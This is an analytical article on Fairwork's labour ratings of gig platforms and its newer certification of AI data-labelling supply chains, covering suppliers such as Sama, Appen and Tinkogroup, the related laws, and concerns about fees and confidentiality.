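The oldest score listed in Fairwork's *Urban Company (India)* is an eight, which includes a point for worker voice because the company had a documented channel and had responded to complaints. The four later scores range from five to seven, and none includes a point for representation, so Fairwork stopped crediting the company for listening to its workers. Urban Company still led the Indian ratings with the grocery platform BigBasket in October 2024, according to headlines collected by Fairwork. Four months earlier, hundreds of women had joined a protest at its Bengaluru office over new working conditions, according to a union statement quoted in Pushkarna's *India* (2024). Counterview's *Safety, pay and job security drive Urban Company gig workers’ protest* (2025) reports that workers in Gurugram delivered another list of demands about safety, pay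 and job security in 2025.

A platform's high score can be accurate even when its workers have good reason to protest. Urban Company did better than its Indian rivals on what Fairwork measures, but its workers objected to commissions, job quotas and blocked accounts, which a ten-point score covers only in part. Protests may also be more common where workers are well organised. But a customer who saw the company at the top of the table in 2020 could easily have concluded that its workers were content. Using good scores as publicity risks giving this impression, most of all when every other platform is worse.

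The protests are another possible explanation for improvements at Urban Company. WageIndicator's *Urban Company Protests* attributes the improvements to pressure from the women who work there rather than to the ratings. The commission cut came soon after the October march, which supports that view.

### What critics say

Published criticism from outside the project is scarce, and most of it comes from the platforms. Uber refused to take part in the Brazilian ratings and argued that Fairwork judges platforms by the standards of traditional employment and ignores the flexibility that drivers value. Fairwork replied that Uber's defence of false self-employment was not progress towards decent work. Better data would not settle the argument, because the two sides disagree about what platforms owe their workers.

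The cleaning platform Parafuzo made a more specific complaint. It told Fairwork that all its workers in Brazil earned more than 15 reais an hour after costs, roughly twice the legal minimum, and that it provided free accident insurance, yet it scored zero. Fairwork thanked the company for cooperating and replied that a platform must meet every standard in a threshold to earn the point. This states the rule fairly, but Fairwork did not say which pay standard Parafuzo had missed or whether it doubted the figures. The published reply is weak on this point because a company can hardly correct a fault that nobody has identified.

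The ride-hailing company 99 complained that nobody had contacted it for an interview. Fairwork listed four messages it had sent between January and August 2025 and said the company had answered only the last, which asked for comment. Scale AI called parts of the cloudwork evaluation "overly subjective" and wanted more credit for Remotasks' changes.

Lawyers have focused on the ratings' lack of legal force. *Protecting platform workers*, an article in the repository of the University of the Western Cape, one of Fairwork's founding partners, presents the ratings as a way to put reputational pressure on platforms, and legislation as the remedy for those that will not comply voluntarily. Fairwork agrees, and treats the low cloudwork scores as evidence that governments need to step in, so the project's defenders and its legal critics differ little on this question. A rating can persuade a willing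 company such as Translated, but it has no influence over a company such as Uber that rejects the exercise and can tolerate a score of zero.

### Ratings and binding rules

Governments have begun to write binding rules for platforms. The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive requires member states to presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts point to control by the platform, unless the platform proves otherwise. It also gives workers, including the self-employed, rights over their data and over automated decisions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive sets no rate of pay, so its effect on earnings depends on how many workers gain employee status and the minimum wage that comes with it. In Germany, there is a separate debate over whether food delivery companies should have to employ riders directly, as meat companies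 have had to do with their workers since 2021.

In June 2025 the International Labour Organization's annual conference backed a convention on decent work in the platform economy. Conventions bind only the countries that ratify them. The draft proposals from early 2025 would also have let governments exclude "limited categories" of platforms and workers, and Fairwork worries that governments could use this exception to leave out cloudwork.

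Since 2024, Australia's Fair Work Commission, a public tribunal unrelated to Fairwork, has had the power to set minimum standards for some platform workers who are not employees, and a pay order followed in August 2026. A platform covered by such an order must pay what it requires, whether or not the platform agrees with the principle behind it, while Fairwork can only withhold a point from a platform's rating.

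A law can still require less than Fairwork does. Uruguay's 2025 law lets platforms engage workers as employees or as independent contractors, and guarantees the minimum wage and a 48-hour week only to employees. Contractors get accident cover, social security and the right to bargain collectively. A platform could therefore obey the law but fail Fairwork's first pay threshold, which applies regardless of a worker's employment status. Uruguay's main union federation rejected the law.

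Most of the new laws also deal mainly with drivers and couriers. The EU directive covers cloudwork too, but it does little for a freelancer in Kenya with an American client. Voluntary standards therefore matter more in cloudwork than in delivery, even though they are no easier to enforce.

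## Certifying the labour behind AI systems

Fairwork's first study of data work for AI, in 2023, examined Sama, a company with a good reputation. Sama labels training data at sites in Kenya and Uganda for clients that have included Microsoft and Meta. Unlike a platform, it hires its workers on contracts and sells what they produce. It was also a certified B Corp, meaning it had passed a review of its social and environmental record. Sama invited the researchers in, and at first they could not give it any points. According to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *The Unmagical World of AI*, workers told the researchers about insecure contracts, unpaid working time and gender-based discrimination.

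Sama's managers responded with 24 changes and promises, including a limit on the working week and more training on sexual harassment. Sama had five points by the time the findings came out in *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (2023), a report for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group.

Two years later it had three. In its follow-up, Fairwork (2025) could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of the 24 commitments. One-year contracts, for example, had not become the default. Sama had raised its lowest Kenyan salary by about 2%, to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, still below independent estimates of a living wage. Workers whose contracts had ended could be "benched", waiting without pay to hear whether Sama would rehire them. This time the company refused the researchers access to its sites and would not approve a survey of all staff, so they found 32 current and recent workers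 through unions, other contacts and a public call.

Part of the fall reflects stricter scoring. In 2023 Fairwork gave points for promises, but in 2025 it required policies already in force or promises that had led to real improvements. It still gave the minimum-wage point for a rewritten overtime policy, although workers had reported that compulsory meetings and corrections could go unpaid.

Appen, another data supplier, was more cooperative. It employed about 1,400 data workers at a site in Imus, near Manila, where managers hosted a visit and helped to publicise a survey. Fairwork (2025) drew on 129 survey responses and 14 interviews, gave the site four points and recorded 15 changes. On some projects, workers had to log eight hours of "tool time", and the software began counting them as idle after two minutes without activity. One woman said she and her colleagues moved each other's mice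 so they could go to the toilet.

Fairwork also assessed Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian company that subcontracts some of its work. The company put the researchers in touch with its subcontractors and their workers, some of whom were working amid armed conflict, according to GPAI's *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (2025).

### Why Fairwork added certification

A supplier controls only some of its workers' conditions. When a client had no tasks for Appen, the company put workers on unpaid leave. When a client withdrew a project, the workers' contracts could end. One worker reported being told, "The client is the client; they pay us." Sama could promise year-long contracts more easily if its clients committed to buying a year's work.

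Fairwork similarly argues in its *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) that public benchmarking can identify gaps, but improvements may remain "partial or temporary" unless companies write the standards into their purchasing and supplier agreements. Fairwork therefore certifies the lead firm, the company that commissions data work and can set terms for its suppliers. This approach returns to Graham's 2017 plan, which also targeted the buyers of digital work.

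The scheme began inside the university project. Fairwork announced its launch in reports on Sama and Appen, published in December 2025. In March 2026 the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) introduced two staff members who were developing the audits and certification. CorpSignals' *Fairwork Ltd* (2026), a summary of company-register data, dates the separate certification body, Fairwork Ltd, from 19 March 2026. Richard Heeks and Patrick Feuerstein became directors on 30 April. Graham is executive director. Fairwork's *Certification for the human labour behind AI* describes the company as a non-profit spun out of the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB.

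The university project continues to research and rate companies, and says its work "informed" an independent certification framework. But Graham, Feuerstein and Heeks belong to both the project and the certification company, and the university site still advertises certification and directs enquiries to the company's email address. Either may have issued a document headed "Fairwork", so readers may need to check which one did.

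### What the AI principles add

The AI principles keep the same five headings and ten points, but adapt the requirements to data work. Fairwork Ltd's current version adds rules such as these:

- Working time includes the tests that people take to qualify for a project. For piecework, the company must estimate how long a task or test will take and pay at least the minimum hourly wage for that time. If the minimum wage is 9 an hour, a 40-minute test must pay at least 6.
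- Workers must know before they accept a job that it may involve violent or distressing content. Safeguards should include limits on exposure, a right to switch tasks without penalty, and counselling. A company that cannot provide such safeguards must turn the project down.
- Where AI systems are involved in the work, the company must explain both how a system behaves in general and why it produced a particular decision. Workers can appeal against automated decisions that affect their pay, opportunities or jobs.
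- Companies may use continuous webcam monitoring or persistent keystroke tracking only if it is strictly necessary and proportionate.
- A company that subcontracts work must check that the subcontractor meets the same standards.

Some of these rules also appear in the university project's version, which took effect on 10 November 2025, but Fairwork Ltd's wording is weaker in two places. The project's version requires paid leave and the option of a permanent contract after three years, whatever a worker's formal status. The company's version requires them only "where there is an employment relationship". Unless Fairwork interprets that phrase broadly, a supplier could avoid both requirements by using contractors, the loophole the original principles tried to close.

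The other change is to the second point for representation. Under the project's version, a company earns it by giving workers a meaningful role in governance, or by recognising a workers' body and moving towards a collective agreement. Under Fairwork Ltd's version, if no workers' body exists or has asked for recognition, a company can earn the point by holding formal talks with outside workers' organisations about possible forms of representation. Talks are easier to arrange than a collective agreement, so earning the point is now weaker evidence of workers' power.

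### From application to certificate

To be eligible for certification, a lead firm must commission AI-related work through suppliers, know which suppliers matter, have enough commercial leverage to make them cooperate, and let Fairwork contact workers. Certification cannot go ahead if a supplier denies access or anyone obstructs contact with workers. A client of Sama seeking certification would therefore have needed to secure the access that Sama refused in 2025.

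| Stage | What happens | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Fairwork and the firm agree which project to assess and identify its suppliers. Fairwork establishes the local law and wage benchmarks. | 4–8 weeks |
| 3 | Fairwork examines contracts, payroll and oversight systems, and interviews managers at the lead firm and its suppliers. | 6–10 weeks |
| 4 | Fairwork contacts workers, who take part anonymously and voluntarily. | 6–10 weeks |
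| 5–6 | The firm checks the draft findings for factual errors and agrees a corrective plan with deadlines. | 7–12 weeks |
| 7–9 | Fairwork gives its decision, verifies the corrections and continues to monitor the project. | Ongoing |

The stages before the decision add up to 23 to 40 weeks.

A certificate normally covers one project or body of contracted work. Labelling, content moderation, quality checks, transcription and AI-supported customer service are in scope, but computing infrastructure, model development and specialised engineering usually are not. An AI company could therefore certify the labelling for one product and leave its other suppliers unexamined, although Fairwork says it will refuse a scope too narrow for a credible assessment.

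Certification has two levels. "Fairwork Onboard" lasts 12 months and means that Fairwork has examined the project, the firm has accepted the findings, and a binding corrective plan is in place. "Fairwork Endorsed" means that the firm has carried out the plan and remedied the harms, and that Fairwork has verified continuing improvements for workers. This level remains valid as long as progress continues.

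A firm can also buy a one-time, confidential audit. Fairwork Ltd and Fairwork's *Certification Pathways*, on the university site, both treat this audit as separate from certification. But Fairwork's *Building Fair AI Supply Chains*, another page on the university site, lists Onboard as the recognition for audit-only clients. The difference matters because audit-only clients have not committed to making any improvements.

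The timing is also unclear. *Certification Pathways* puts the follow-up evaluation 12 to 24 months after a firm starts making its changes, by which time a 12-month Onboard certificate could have expired.

### The Tinkogroup evaluation

Fairwork's 2026 evaluation of Tinkogroup shows the kind of evidence a certificate might rest on, although it was publicly funded research rather than a certification. Tinkogroup is an Estonian data supplier with about 55 workers, mainly in Ukraine. All are independent contractors, and they typically work 30 to 40 hours a week. At Fairwork's request, the company invited them to take a survey. The researchers received 23 eligible responses and interviewed eight of the respondents.

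The workers earned an average of about 17,000 hryvnias ($387) a month, almost twice Ukraine's minimum wage of 8,647 hryvnias but below living-wage estimates for the cities where they live. Many reported financial strain. Pay arrived on time, but some workers did not know whether they could charge for waiting or for certain meetings.

Tinkogroup submitted its first evidence in January 2026, and the assessment ended in February. By then Tinkogroup had made 15 changes, all to written policies, procedures or contracts. It clarified which hours were payable, removed a 10% annual cap on pay rises and introduced its first formal policy against harassment. A new safety policy lets workers refuse high-risk tasks and limits how long they can spend on disturbing material. These protections are useful, but Fairwork warns that their effect depends on how well Tinkogroup applies them, and a few weeks was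 too short a time to find that out.

Other problems remained:

- Tinkogroup had no living-wage benchmark and no plan to raise rates towards one.
- Contractors got no paid leave and no income when they were ill.
- New workers spent two months as trainees without a written contract setting out their pay or how the arrangement could end.
- The company removed a clause allowing termination "for any reason" from one document but left it in another.
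- Contractors could ask for a review of their status after three years, but Tinkogroup did not have to agree and could withdraw the policy whenever it liked.
- Workers had no collective body, and the company had made no written commitment to recognise one.

Fairwork did not publish a score for Tinkogroup. It explains that a final report need not disclose one, but writes in the same document that "scores are reported publicly". Its recommendations cover six of the ten thresholds, which suggests that Tinkogroup met the other four, but readers should not have to work that out.

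If Tinkogroup did score four, some of its points were based on policies that were only weeks old. Fairwork had refused Sama a management point because its new safeguards had not yet changed practice. The difference in treatment may be fair, because Sama's workers still reported bullying, while Tinkogroup's generally described their managers as supportive. But Tinkogroup's workers had heard about the survey from the company, whereas Fairwork recruited Sama's independently. Critical workers may be cautious when their own company invites them to take part, and a public call may attract the people with the most complaints.

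### Paying for a confidential assessment

Lead firms pay for certification, and Fairwork quotes each a price based on the number of suppliers, their locations and the depth of the work. The platforms in the early ratings paid nothing. A certifier that depends on fees has a reason to please its clients, and research on factory audits suggests that this can affect findings. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. In Fairwork's scheme the buyer pays, which is the better arrangement, but the buyer also receives the certificate, and Fairwork has to judge its purchasing practices.

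Fairwork answers that it is a non-profit with "no commercial stake in the outcome of any certification". As a company limited by guarantee, it has no shareholders who could profit from a lenient decision. But it still needs income, and strict decisions could drive clients away. Its marketing is already less careful than its research. On its certification site, Fairwork claims improved conditions for more than 16 million workers and notes only that its figures are "illustrative". The 16 million figure may be inflated in the same way as the cloudwork estimate.

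Confidentiality is a bigger problem. Audit reports, even those on certified firms, stay private unless the client chooses to publish them; a certified firm's report appears only "where publication is agreed". A cautious company may be more willing to open its records if the report is private, and the findings can help it prepare for European due-diligence law. But unlike a platform in a league table, a lead firm can keep a bad result to itself, so workers who gave evidence may never learn what Fairwork concluded.

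The Onboard mark could also mislead. Fairwork sets no minimum score for it, so a lead firm can display it while its suppliers fall short on pay or safety. Fairwork is open about this. It calls the level "transitional" and requires firms to state the mark's level, scope and validity period whenever they use it. But customers may see only a certificate backed by Oxford's reputation. Sama broke its promises, which is a reason not to treat a corrective plan as an improvement. A buyer who sees the Onboard mark should ask for the findings and the plan, and be wary if the firm refuses to share them.

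Certificates have failed badly in other industries. In 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people weeks after the factory was certified under SA8000, one of the codes Fairwork's founders had used. Fairwork's best protection against such a failure is to use anonymous worker testimony alongside company documents and to require participating companies not to retaliate against workers. This protection would be stronger if Fairwork always recruited some of these workers without the employer's help, as it did at Sama.

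Fairwork can also suspend or revoke a certificate if a firm misuses it or fails the follow-up. To do so, it has to hear about problems between assessments and be willing to act against a paying client. Fairwork's Audit Watch, a public channel where workers and insiders can report on AI supply chains, could help it hear about these problems.

No lead firm appears to hold either mark yet. Fairwork names none on its certification site. The two case studies there are of Sama and Humans in the Loop, both suppliers that Fairwork assessed for research. It is still early, since a firm that applied on the day Fairwork Ltd was incorporated could expect a decision between late August and late December 2026, and Endorsed status would take longer.
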